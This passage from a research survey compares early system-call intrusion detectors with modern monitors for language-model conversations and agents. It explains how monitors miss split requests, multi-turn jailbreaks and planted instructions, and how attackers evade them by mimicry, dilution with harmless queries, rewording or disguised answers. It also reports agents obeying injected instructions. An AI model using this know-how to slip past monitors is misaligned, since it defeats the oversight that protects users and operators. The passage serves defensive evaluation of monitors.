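In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest and colleagues present this as an advantage. An attacker who has studied the program's code still does not know what is normal on a particular machine, and an attack that goes undetected at one site may trigger an alarm at another. They add that, in later work, the same programs on three computers differed on average in 22–25% of their pairs of calls.

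The difference between sites also has a drawback, because a table from New Mexico would have flagged much of the ordinary printing at MIT. This suggests measuring a conversation monitor's false-positive rate again whenever the monitor moves to a new product or a new group of users. The 29% figure does not carry over to conversation monitors. Stide treats any unfamiliar window as a mismatch, while a language model can recognise a harmless request in unfamiliar wording, so its results should change less from one place to another. A company that runs one monitor for all its users also gets none of the protection that Forrest and colleagues see in variety.

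The attack on lpr, by contrast, looked nearly the same at both sites. It produced 16 different unfamiliar windows at New Mexico and the same 16 plus one more at MIT. Hofmeyr and colleagues concluded that such windows could serve as signatures of known attacks. If harmful behaviour generally varies less between sites than normal behaviour does, that would favour today's conversation monitors, which work from a description of harm. But this was one attack script run twice, and people who want the same harmful help can ask for it in many ways.

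### False alarms in daily use

The researchers also used the lpr recordings to measure false alarms on real work. They built a table from up to 700 randomly chosen MIT jobs, tested it on 2,066 others and repeated this 100 times. They set the threshold as high as they could while still catching their one lpr attack, so a window counted as abnormal only if it differed from every stored window in at least four of its ten places.

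False alarms averaged about one per 100 jobs, or two a day across the laboratory. With 1,400 training jobs, the rate was one a day. If one real attack on lpr occurred each year and raised a single alarm, roughly one alarm in 730 would be real at two false alarms a day.

The results were better when the researchers trained on the earliest 700 jobs, as a real installation would. The remaining jobs produced only six false alarms. Three came from trying to print on a machine that lacked a necessary file, and three from printing a file through a link to it. Hofmeyr and colleagues did not count the first three as false, because the missing file was a real fault.

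They also cautioned that, with only one program and one attack, they could not say how many false alarms there would be if the threshold had to catch several different attacks. A subtler attack would have needed a lower threshold, which would have caused more false alarms.

Doubling the training data halved the false alarms because lpr, a printing program, does a limited number of things, and the table of normal system-call sequences had begun to cover them. More examples of harmless conversations should also help a conversation monitor, but people keep finding new things to talk about, so there is little reason to expect its false alarms to fall as they did for lpr.

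Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred missed attacks to false alarms. They reasoned that an attacker has to get past every layer of defence, so if each of three independent layers misses half of all attacks, only one attack in eight gets past them all, but false alarms add up from layer to layer. This reasoning applies when any layer can raise an alarm by itself. In a cascade, a second detector has to agree, which reduces false alarms but adds to the missed attacks. Many AI services combine a cascade with the model's own refusals, so neither case describes them completely.

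### Simple tables against statistical models

Stide ignores how often a window occurs and does not use probabilities, so a more sophisticated model seemed likely to do better. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) tested this by comparing four methods on eight programs, most of them recorded in real use. The sendmail recording alone contained 44.5 million calls.

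| Method | What it learns from normal traces | What counts as a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| stide | Which windows occur | A window that is not on record |
| t-stide | Which windows occur, and how often | A window that is not on record, or that makes up less than 0.001% of the training data |
| RIPPER | Rules that predict the last call in a window from the earlier ones | A call that breaks one of the more reliable rules |
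| Hidden Markov model | The probabilities of moving between hidden states, and of each state producing each call | A call that the model could produce only by an improbable step |

A hidden Markov model treats a program as moving between states that nobody can observe directly. One state might correspond to reading a document and would make the call *read* very likely. Researchers had used such models successfully to recognise speech and analyse DNA. Training one on the largest data set took about two months, whereas each of the other methods took a few hours.

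For most of the programs there was only one kind of attack, and a method either caught it or did not. Warrender and colleagues therefore averaged the detection rates over all the programs and chose a threshold for each method that gave an average above 95%. Stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov model all reached 96.9%. Each missed two traces, both from a version of the login program with a back door. RIPPER missed three and reached 95.3%.

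They then compared false positives at those thresholds on the six recordings that were long enough. They counted every decision separately, because a program may run for days and raise many alarms. A typical trace has around a thousand calls, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about one false alarm per trace. They thought a practical detector's rate had to be well below that.

For any one method, the false-positive rate varied between programs by several orders of magnitude. The worst results came from sendmail, the most complicated program, and from lpr at New Mexico. The differences between methods on the same program were much smaller. T-stide was consistently the worst, and none of the other three was best on every program. The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average, but two months of training had given it very little advantage.

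The experiment by Warrender and colleagues shows that the regularity of the watched program mattered more than the choice among the four methods tested. All four methods read system calls, and the large differences in results were between programs. The researchers concluded more broadly that the choice of "data stream", meaning what the detector watches, matters more than the method of analysis. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not compare system calls with another kind of record, such as network traffic.

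The result suggests that comparing conversation monitors on a single dataset can mislead. Testing one monitor on traffic from several products may reveal more than testing several monitors on traffic from one product. The choice of model still matters. The four methods all did fairly well on system-call data that were simple enough for a lookup table, but conversations are more complex. In the tests on coding agents described earlier, a language model wrongly flagged far fewer clean runs than fixed text patterns did.

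T-stide, which differed from stide only in treating rare windows as suspicious, failed on traces where a few sequences make up nearly all the data. The screen-locking program xlock, for example, repeated the same five calls over and over. Many ordinary sequences were rare by comparison, so t-stide flagged them. Conversations probably follow a similar pattern, with a few very common subjects and a great many uncommon ones, so a monitor that treated rarity as a sign of misuse would be likely to flag people with unusual jobs or hobbies.

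### Why a window of six?

Hofmeyr and colleagues noticed that windows shorter than six calls missed one of their attacks, and six became a customary setting, though nobody knew why it worked. Another group was surprised to find that a window of two was just as good on its own data. *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) explained why six worked.

They began with what they called a minimal foreign sequence, a sequence of calls that never occurs in the normal traces although every shorter piece of it does. The small example from the start of this section contains one, *read, mmap, open*. The normal trace includes the pairs *read, mmap* and *mmap, open*, but never the full sequence. A detector with a window of two finds both pairs on record and reports nothing, while a detector with a window of three catches the sequence.

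To test the idea under controlled conditions, Tan and Maxion generated an artificial trace of a million events, almost all of it the numbers 1 to 8 repeated in order. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine events into similar test traces and ran stide with windows of two to 15 events, for a total of 112 combinations. Stide detected the sequence whenever the window was at least as long, and missed it in the other 28 cases.

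More training can't remove this blind spot, because extra normal data only adds windows to the table, which can turn mismatches into matches but not matches into mismatches. A longer locality frame or a lower threshold doesn't help either, because both rely on counting mismatches and there are none here.

Tan and Maxion also tested a detector that estimates the probability of each event from the events before it. It detected the inserted sequences at every window length, even when the window was too short to hold the whole sequence. The test favored this detector, though, because it responds to rarity and the researchers had built the foreign sequences out of rare pieces. T-stide's results on real programs show that sensitivity to rarity can also cause false alarms.

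Tan and Maxion then went back to the New Mexico recordings. In 10 of the 11 attack and fault traces that they list for sendmail, the shortest minimal foreign sequence had two calls. In the remaining trace, one run of the attack through the decoding feature, it had six. Without that trace, a window of two would have been enough instead of six. They were not sure that the attack had caused those six calls, which might have been normal behaviour missing from the training data.

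Nobody can therefore work out the right window length from normal data alone, because it depends on attacks that have not happened yet. The obvious response is to make the window very long, but later measurements showed that this can make detection less accurate. Tan and Maxion had thought it would only waste computing power. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, trained detectors on 21 days of data from a name server, which translates internet names into addresses, and tested them on the following 12 days. They counted every mismatch as a false alarm.

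| Window length | False alarms a day, whole windows | False alarms a day, pairs of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 307 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 1,534 | 7.1 |

Storing whole windows of 32 calls produced more than one false alarm a minute. A longer window is more likely to contain a harmless combination of calls that has never occurred before.

The right-hand column shows the original 1996 method, which stores pairs of calls and which most researchers had by then abandoned. It accepts any combination whose pairs are all familiar. With a window of six, the table of pairs accepted over nine million sequences, while the table of whole windows accepted fewer than a thousand. The larger set leaves more room for mimicry, an attack shaped to look normal. The results also qualify the conclusion that the choice of model hardly matters, since changing only how the same calls were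 stored cut false alarms on the name server about 35-fold. The gap was much smaller on sendmail and smaller still on lpr, so here too the program had a large influence.

Inoue and Somayaji also tried a window of 20 calls in which they compared only eight randomly chosen positions. False alarms fell from 307 a day with whole windows to about four. In a trial against one attack, the detector still reported about as many anomalies as before. One attack is thin evidence, but the result suggests that a detector can cover a long window without raising many false alarms.

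The nearest equivalent in conversations is a harmful request split across many messages. A monitor that reads ten messages at a time will miss a task spread over 30 if each stretch of ten looks harmless, just as stide misses an anomalous sequence longer than its window. Better training on ten-message stretches won't help, because no stretch contains the evidence. This part of the inference is strong because it depends only on what the monitor reads. Stide's exact rule does not carry over, since a language model may flag one part of a request without reading the rest. A language model may also read all 30 messages and fail to connect them, whereas stide always detects an anomalous sequence that fits in its window.

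The rise in false alarms carries over less well to AI conversations. It comes from exact matching, under which any sequence becomes unique once it is long enough. In the jailbreak tests described earlier, giving a monitor more of the conversation reduced the number of harmless conversations it flagged.

### Attacks that ignored the detector

All the detection rates in this section come from attacks by people who were not trying to avoid detection. Warrender and colleagues took their attacks from public security advisories, and the earlier experiments also relied on published scripts. The people who wrote those scripts wanted to get into a computer and had no reason to care about the order of their system calls, which the detectors checked for anomalies.

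The rates also depend partly on how the researchers set their thresholds. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose the threshold for lpr so that it would catch the attack they already had, and Warrender and colleagues chose theirs after looking at the detection results. An administrator has to choose a threshold before the attack happens. The experiments also used few attacks, with only five successful ones in the main 1998 tests, so missing or adding one would have changed the totals noticeably.

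Hofmeyr and colleagues named some attacks that they expected their detector to miss. In one kind, the attacker seizes a file after a program creates it but before the program restricts access to it. The program still makes its usual calls, so the trace is normal. Attackers did nothing to create these gaps. Tan and Maxion asked whether someone who knew the detector could create such gaps on purpose, by altering an attack until its trace looked normal, and reported early signs that this was possible.

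A conversation monitor's score on a collection of old jailbreaks has the same limitation if the people who wrote them were trying to get past the model rather than that monitor. The gap between the score and real performance may be wider for conversations, because someone who wrote a sendmail script usually couldn't see the detector's alarms, while a chatbot user finds out at once when a monitor blocks a request and can then reword it.

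## Laboratory experiments on conversation monitors

Since 2025, researchers have tested conversation monitors mainly on attacks that unfold over many messages. Some are split requests, and others are jailbreaks that lead a model step by step towards something it would have refused if asked outright. As in the system-call experiments, most of the attacks come from fixed collections and do not adapt to the monitor. The researchers wanted to know how much a monitor gains by reading more of the trace, and one group also checked whether the monitor raised the alarm at the right moment.

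### Reading all the requests so far

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor made by prompting an ordinary language model to detect harmful tasks split across several requests. After each new request, the monitor reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It stops the conversation once that probability passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues tested ten models as monitors. According to Pramod and colleagues, who later reran the prompts, a small model did better than far more expensive reasoning models if its prompt included worked examples or told it to reason step by step.

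To build the test set, DecomposedHarm, the researchers broke harmful tasks for AI agents into series of harmless-looking requests, and people checked the results. The part for agents has 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful series has between three and thirteen requests, and a label marks the request that puts the harmful goal within reach. An alarm counts as a detection if it comes at or before that request and as a miss if it comes later. An alarm at the first request therefore counts as a detection even if nothing about that request is suspicious.

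Chen and colleagues also alternated the harmful series with unrelated harmless requests, which made the harmful goal harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues ran a milder version of this test, in which each gap between two harmful requests had a 50% chance of containing one harmless request. Every monitor's detection rate fell, but only by one to five percentage points at the same false-positive limit. Most of these monitors processed the whole conversation, so the extra requests could make the harmful ones harder to pick out but could not displace them from the monitor's input.

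Researchers often compare monitors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The 88% reported earlier for a detector of hijacked agents was an AUC of 0.88, which does not depend on how rare attacks are.

Pramod and colleagues had nine language models rate how harmful an agent's latest action was, first from that message alone and then from the whole conversation up to it. Context raised the AUC of every model, by between 0.02 and 0.07. The gain was modest partly because the agent's own message often made the harm clear. Even without context, every model had an AUC of at least 0.86.

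The advice about prompts held up less well. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, the prompts containing worked examples gave between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations the highest score, so no threshold could keep the false-positive rate within 10%. Step-by-step reasoning made the monitor write 49 to 80 times as much text but raised its AUC by less than 0.04. With Qwen3.6, step-by-step reasoning made every prompt slightly worse. The rerun was not an exact repeat, because the monitors also read the results of the agent's tool calls, but it suggests that a prompt that works well with one model needs retesting with the next.

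### Remembering each user

A user can spread the parts of a split request over several conversations, so Brown and colleagues tested monitors that keep a record of each user. They needed questions that a strong model would refuse and a weak one could not answer. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write more dangerous versions of multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public collection about knowledge that could help with misuse. They kept a question only if several strong models gave the same answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models without safeguards got it wrong in at least four runs out of five. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions on biology. Another 15 covered cybersecurity.

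Next, the researchers broke both the new questions and the original WMDP questions into harmless-looking parts and tested whether a detector could tell the two sets of parts apart. They counted the parts of WMDP questions as harmless because leading models refuse almost none of the WMDP questions. The researchers ran the same test on jailbreak prompts made from the two sets of questions.

| Detector, reading one message at a time | AUC on jailbreak prompts | AUC on parts of split requests |
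|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 after training on a fifth of the prompts | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The parts of split requests were harder to spot, even after the detector was trained on examples of the same attack. But each part inherits the label of the question it came from, so a part of a dangerous question counts as an attack even if the answer is in any textbook. No detector could recognise such a part without context, so the low figures are due to the messages as well as the detector. The harmless parts were also unusually close in subject to the harmful ones, since most people who use a chatbot don't ask about pathogens or malware.

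To test monitors' memory, Brown and colleagues simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries. The simplest monitor read only a user's most recent queries, fewer than 100. It worked well when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when most were harmless, because these pushed the harmful ones out of the range it read. Stide loses older evidence in the same way, because its count covers only the last 20 windows.

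The alternative was to keep the 30 most suspicious queries from the user's whole history, however old, and have a language model read them together and decide whether the user was an attacker. With this memory, the AUC of Llama-3-70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while that of the much smaller Llama Guard model that the researchers had trained on the attack rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A record of past events therefore seems to help little without a model that can interpret it.

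The weak point of this design is that the 30 are picked by a detector that scores queries one at a time, the task at which detectors did badly. A part that looks innocent may never reach the model that could have connected it with the others. Brown and colleagues also found that enough harmless queries could still considerably raise the false-positive rate of every detector they tried. Heavy users probably face more false alarms too, because the 30 most suspicious of 400 innocent questions will tend to look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 40.

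Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts to escape the record takes attackers effort and may itself look unusual to the company.

### When the first alarm comes

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to measure when in a conversation a monitor raises the alarm, which a detection rate for whole conversations leaves out. It has about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent working through tasks with tools. Of these, 1,165 are split requests and their harmless counterparts, 582 are split requests with harmless ones mixed in, 2,828 contain an instruction that an outsider has planted in material the agent reads, and 1,644 end in a refusal. Gemma 4 wrote most of the agent's messages and simulated the tools, so real traffic may look different. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were prompted, and the other three came from two guard models, one of which they ran with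 two policies.

For each harmful transcript they define a "harm window":

`W = [E, O_exec]`

Here *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. *O* is the first message in which it commits to the overall harmful goal, and *O_exec* is the first tool call from that point on, which carries the goal out. (If no tool call follows, *O_exec* is *O* itself.) The first alarm, *t\**, is on time if

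`E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec`

An alarm is early if it comes before *E*, late if it comes after *O_exec*, and on time otherwise. The detection rate is the sum of the early, on-time and late shares. The aim is to maximize the on-time share while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It later uses the passwords that come back. At message 67 it commits to passing on confidential financial data, which it does with a tool call at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 14 is early, because the unsent draft has not hurt anybody, and an alarm at message 71 is late. Windows for split requests had a median length of ten messages.

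These are the results for split requests with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| Monitor | AUC | Detection rate | First alarm on time | On time, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Reads everything, judges the overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
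| Reads selected quotations | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

The monitor that judged overall intent had the best AUC and caught 96% of the attacks, but its first alarm fell inside the harm window in only 17% of them. A two-step monitor had the best timing, at 50%. One model call copied out passages relevant to how suspicious the agent was, and a second call judged only those passages and the user's opening message.

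Even these figures overstate how well the monitors did, because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold for each measure after seeing the results. The 96% and the 17% may therefore come from different thresholds. For the last column, they fixed one threshold beforehand, using 58 set-aside harmless conversations. The intent monitor's on-time share then fell to 4%. The monitor that saw only the current message overtook the one that judged the latest action in full context, so the ranking in the middle columns is not very reliable.

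With the threshold fixed in advance, no monitor had more than 3% late alarms, and nearly all the mistimed alarms were early. This was partly due to how messages were scored. The intent monitor scored every message, including the user's, and often raised the alarm at the request just before the agent's first harmful step, one message outside the window. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its on-time share rose from 17% to 41%.

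They also examined 21 alarms that were more than one message early. Eighteen were about preparation, such as drafting a forged document, which the labels deliberately leave out. Two were about steps that were already harmful, so the label was too late, and one had no basis. The labels are also uncertain. A Claude model placed *E* in each transcript, and when a model from another company repeated the task on 40 of them, it chose exactly the same message in 27.

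An early alarm still prevents the harm, and a human reviewer might well welcome one about a forged document. But it also flags people whose conversations begin the same way and would have gone no further. A monitor that raises an alarm only at the agent's first harmful step avoids flagging them and still leaves time to stop the later steps.

Larger models were not much better at timing. In the Qwen3.5 family, the monitor that judged the latest action had an on-time share of 47% with 2 billion parameters and 52% with 27 billion. The 10% limit on false positives was also generous. When the researchers lowered it to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations had received the highest score.

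### Judging the request or the action

The same intent monitor was barely better than guessing on planted instructions, with an AUC of 0.52. All 2,828 transcripts in this part of the benchmark contain such an instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881, which count as harmful, and ignores it in the other 947, which count as harmless. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the highest score, because the planted instruction looks just as malicious when the agent ignores it.

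The monitor that judged the agent's latest action read the same text with the same model and had an AUC of 0.985. It caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts at the 10% limit, and the first alarm was on time in 95%. Chen and colleagues' prompts, which also judge the content of the requests, did as badly as the intent monitor, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.59. Pramod and colleagues then changed one of these prompts so that the monitor read the agent's messages too and judged what the agent did. Its AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma 4, and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

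The intent monitor's alarms were arguably not false, since every transcript did contain an attack on the agent, and a company might want to know about it. But an alarm that goes off whether or not the attack works cannot be used to decide when to stop the agent. Forrest and colleagues chose to watch a program's actions instead of its input for a similar reason. Unlike stide, a conversation monitor also requires someone to word a question for a model to answer, and the wording can matter more than the choice of model.

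Guard models come with preset categories to check for, and neither Llama Guard 4 nor Qwen3Guard has one for an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave. Llama Guard 4's AUC was 0.91 on split requests but 0.80 on planted instructions, and Qwen3Guard's was 0.90 on split requests but 0.63 on planted instructions. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the benchmark's own policy list did not change how well it detected planted instructions.

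All the prompted monitors did poorly on transcripts in which the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues made these transcripts by copying a harmful conversation up to a certain point and having the agent refuse to go on. When the refusal came at the agent's first harmful step, the intent monitor flagged between 82% and 99% of the conversations on nine of the ten models that ran it. On most models it scored the refusal message itself at 8 or more out of 10. Apparently, a monitor that judges where the whole conversation is heading treats a refusal that mentions fraud as further evidence of fraud.

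Monitors that judged the agent's action nearly always scored the refusal as harmless, yet on most models they still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations because of something earlier in the conversation. The benchmark counts all of these flags as false positives. The users had been working towards something harmful, so this standard is harsher than that of Hofmeyr and colleagues, who treated alarms about failed attacks as useful warnings. Many of the alarms would justify looking at the account, but interrupting the conversation would add nothing because the agent was about to refuse anyway.

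### A precision of 95.9%

The later messages of a multi-turn jailbreak are usually easier to recognise as harmful than the parts of a split request. Researchers at the security company Zscaler describe a detector for such jailbreaks in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. The computation needed to process a conversation as one block of text grows with the square of its length, so the detector summarises each message separately and then compares the summaries. It can also check individual words when a summary leaves too much out.

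The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks with 95.9% precision, and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. The strongest competitor, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

The comparison somewhat favours the new detector. It was trained on conversations from the same public chat collections as most of the harmless test conversations, and on several of the types of artificial attack used in the test. The researchers removed test conversations that shared an opening or an ending with the training data, but those that remained were still the kind of material the detector had been trained on.

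Of the test conversations, 5,856 were jailbreaks and 8,182 were harmless, so attacks made up 41.7%. The precision of 95.9% applies only to a service with that share of attacks. With the same detection and false-positive rates, the formula for precision gives very different figures for rarer misuse:

| Share of conversations that are jailbreaks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 41.7% (the test set) | 95.9% |
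| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.03% |

The last row has about 3,000 false alarms for each true one, so at that base rate the detector would be useful mainly as the first stage of a cascade.

It also has a window of the 24 most recent messages and reads at most 256 tokens of each, although the longest conversation in the test set had 102 turns.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

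A detection rate measured on old attacks doesn't guarantee performance on new ones. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a limited guarantee. Its method, also called Conf-Guard, works with any detector that gives a score after each turn. It stops the conversation when the score crosses a threshold, and its contribution is how it sets that threshold.

The developer first collects *n* malicious conversations and marks the last turn at which stopping each one would still keep unsafe answers from the user. The developer then chooses the most lenient threshold that stops enough of these conversations in time. For a target detection rate γ, "enough" means at least

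`(n + 1) × γ`

With 60 conversations and a target γ of 95%, the threshold must stop at least 58 of the 60 in time, because 0.95 × (60 + 1) = 57.95. The added 1 allows for the next attack, which may be harder to catch than any in the collection. Zhang and colleagues prove that this threshold will stop the next malicious conversation in time with a probability of at least γ. The proof holds for any detector, good or bad, and doesn't require knowing how attacks are distributed.

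The same formula gives the number of example conversations a guarantee requires. With 18 conversations, a 95% guarantee would require stopping 18.05 of them, which is impossible, so the method stops every conversation at the start instead. A useful 95% guarantee needs at least 19 examples, and a useful 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

The guarantee puts no limit on false alarms, so a service that refused every conversation would satisfy it. It is also an average over all attacks, so a monitor with a 95% guarantee could miss every attack of one type if that type made up no more than 5% of the total. And it applies to one conversation at a time. If the true detection rate were 95%, someone who started 20 independent malicious conversations would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past the monitor.

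The proof assumes that the collected conversations and the new one are "exchangeable", meaning that their order makes no difference and the new attack could just as easily have been one of those in the collection. Turns within a conversation need not be exchangeable, so the proof still holds if an attacker changes tactics along the way. As an example of a case that fits the assumption, Zhang and colleagues describe a developer who picks testers at random from a fixed pool and has them attack the model. Real attackers do not come from that pool, and they invent new methods, which the researchers acknowledge as a main limitation. When the researchers set the threshold on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the detection rate met the target in most but not all cases.

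Whether Conf-Guard is useful therefore depends on how many innocent conversations it stops. With a threshold that stopped 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks by an AI attacker succeeded. Attacks using prompts from human testers succeeded 20% of the time against an ordinary model and 47% of the time against one that the researchers had set up to comply more readily. The harmless conversations in the human tests came from real chatbot users and may have been harder to recognize as harmless, so the attacks alone may not explain the higher success rates.

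One score that Zhang and colleagues tried measures how far a message lies from the five most similar messages in a collection of harmless ones, which is close to anomaly detection in the 1996 sense. Combining this score with an ordinary jailbreak classifier generally reduced false refusals at the same guaranteed detection rate. Learning what is normal can evidently help with conversations too, at least as a supplement to a description of harm. However, the harmless test conversations were of the same kind as those in the collection. On a public service, the score would probably have trouble with rare but ordinary cases, as t-stide did.

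### More context, and when it helps

In the tests of Conf-Guard, one detector mostly did worse with more context. This detector, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, judged each turn either alone or together with the earlier turns. At the same rate of false refusals, adding the earlier turns let more attacks succeed in nine of twelve comparisons. In one of those nine, the share of successful attacks rose from 23% to 61%. The model may have been too small to use the extra text.

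The Zscaler researchers tested this more directly by changing how their detector combined its message summaries. When it averaged them instead of comparing them with one another, its detection rate fell from 92% to 76% and its false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%, even though it had the same messages. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, caught only 36% of the jailbreaks when given at most the last four turns. So context usually improves detection, but a monitor needs both the earlier messages and a way to relate them.

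Most of these tests barely measure when a monitor raises the alarm. The Zscaler detector scored each test conversation once, using everything up to the user's last message, so some of its successful detections may have come after the user already had a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues count a late stop as a failure, but, like Chen and colleagues, they give full credit for stopping at the first turn. Only Pramod and colleagues penalised both early and late alarms. Of the four monitors in their table above, the one with the highest detection rate had the worst timing.

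## Tests against people trying to evade detection

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design an attack whose trace looks normal. Researchers call this mimicry, and within a few years of the first experiments it was the best-known objection to system-call monitoring.

### Mimicry against system-call detectors

In 2001, in a paper mostly about false alarms, David Wagner and Drew Dean pointed out that a sequence detector could accept an attack if every sequence in it counted as normal. Other researchers had discussed a similar problem for network monitors in 1998. In 2002, Wagner and Paolo Soto demonstrated such an attack against pH, the New Mexico group's Linux extension. By 2008, several groups had automated the search for ways to disguise attacks, and researchers had also found that an attack could do its damage through details of the calls that the detector ignored.

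### Why tuning cannot remove the problem

A detector never has access to everything a program does. Let *x* and *y* be two complete runs of a program, and let *v(x)* and *v(y)* be the traces that the detector records of them. The detector's verdict depends only on the trace, so

`if v(x) = v(y), then verdict(x) = verdict(y)`

If *x* is harmless, *y* is an attack and both produce the same trace, the detector must either raise a false alarm on *x* or miss *y*. A different threshold, more training data or a better statistical model does not help, because the detector still has only the trace to work from.

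Inoue and Somayaji (2006) point out in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that every practical detector records only a few features of a run, so the set of runs it accepts always includes some that are unsafe. In *A Formal Framework for Program Anomaly Detection*, Shu, Yao and Ryder measure how coarse a detector is by the average number of different runs that share one accepted trace. Changing which traces the detector accepts, for instance by moving a threshold, does not change its ability to tell runs apart. They also prove that a detector able to distinguish every pair of runs would need as much computing power as the program it watches.

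Tuning helps with some disguises. A loose model of normal behaviour, such as the 1996 table of pairs, accepts many traces that no harmless run produces. A stricter model can flag those traces but raises more false alarms. However, no model can flag a trace that harmless runs also produce without flagging those runs too. Suppose one trace occurs in 2,000 of a million harmless runs and in five of ten attacks. Flagging it would catch five attacks and raise 2,000 false alarms.

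If an attack's system calls look normal, only a detector that uses more information can catch it. Inoue and Somayaji report that a later detector, which read the arguments of the calls (such as file names) as well as the calls, caught Wagner and Soto's attack. But the extra information gives the detector many more possible patterns to learn, so training takes longer and harmless new behavior sets off more alarms.

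For this reason, Inoue and Somayaji thought the field paid too much attention to mimicry. They judged that an attacker could reasonably have used mimicry to disguise only one of the exploits tested in the original 1996 paper. Most of the others misused features the program already had. Some mimicry-resistant detectors took their rules from the program's own code, which removed false alarms but also made them miss attacks that misused existing features. Somayaji was not a neutral judge, since he had co-written several of the original papers, but the rarity of attacks supports his and Inoue's concern about false alarms.

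### How hard mimicry was in practice

Forrest and colleagues discussed the limits of mimicry in their 2008 retrospective. The attacker needs a flaw, such as a buffer overflow, that lets them run their own code inside the program, but many attacks exploit other kinds of flaws. The disguise also makes the attack longer (17 times as long in one published case), and not every flaw leaves room for a longer attack. Finally, the attacker has to break in before the disguise can begin, and the break-in may set off an alarm.

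They also counted differences between sites, such as the 29% overlap in the printing tables, as an obstacle, because a disguised attack has to match what is normal on the target machine. According to the retrospective, nobody had thoroughly investigated how much protection this gives. Inoue and Somayaji had earlier called the normal profile easy to obtain, since anyone can record a copy of the program at work. Both claims can be true, because such a recording shows what is typical of the program but may miss what is peculiar to the target, though the typical patterns may be enough for some attacks.

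The retrospective also concedes that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade "virtually any system call-based monitoring system" if that system is the only defence. In 2008 it was unclear how feasible this was on machines that randomise where programs keep code and data in memory.

Most of these limits would give a conversation monitor little protection. A chatbot user does not need a flaw that lets them run code, and a modern model accepts very long messages. If a company runs one monitor for everybody, an attacker can practise on the system they want to evade, though the failed attempts may draw attention to their account.

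### Whether the reason carries over to conversations

The structural argument applies in full when an attacker and an innocent user send the same text, as can happen when an attacker splits up a request and some of the parts are harmless. A monitor that reads one message at a time has to treat both senders alike, however capable its model is.

When a monitor reads more text, an attacker has to make more text look innocent. But two people with opposite purposes could in principle have identical conversations. Better detection can't separate them, so the company has to decide as a matter of policy whether to give that help to anyone who asks.

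The main reason to expect conversation monitors to do better is that the harmful help is usually in the text they monitor. A system-call trace records that a program wrote to a file, but not what it wrote. A conversation includes the model's answers, so a monitor that can interpret them can flag harmful instructions no matter who asked or how innocent each question looked. To avoid this, the attacker must get the model to disguise its answers too, or collect harmless pieces and put them together elsewhere.

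### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising an answer may make it worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Grading real bomb instructions is difficult, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then used eight existing jailbreaks to get the answers. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

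Cunningham and colleagues found something similar with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and to 32% under another. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The researchers took only limited comfort from this, because the gap between the two disguises suggested that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

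Later measurements support them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. On average, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. Stronger models follow complicated instructions more easily and have more ability left for the question. Accuracy fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required only recall. In a preliminary test on a task for AI agents, the average loss was 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6.

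Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect stand-in for a long technical procedure, in which one error can ruin every later step. Even so, the loss from disguise shrinks clearly enough as models improve that Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe to release. For now, the loss is still a difference between conversations and system calls.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

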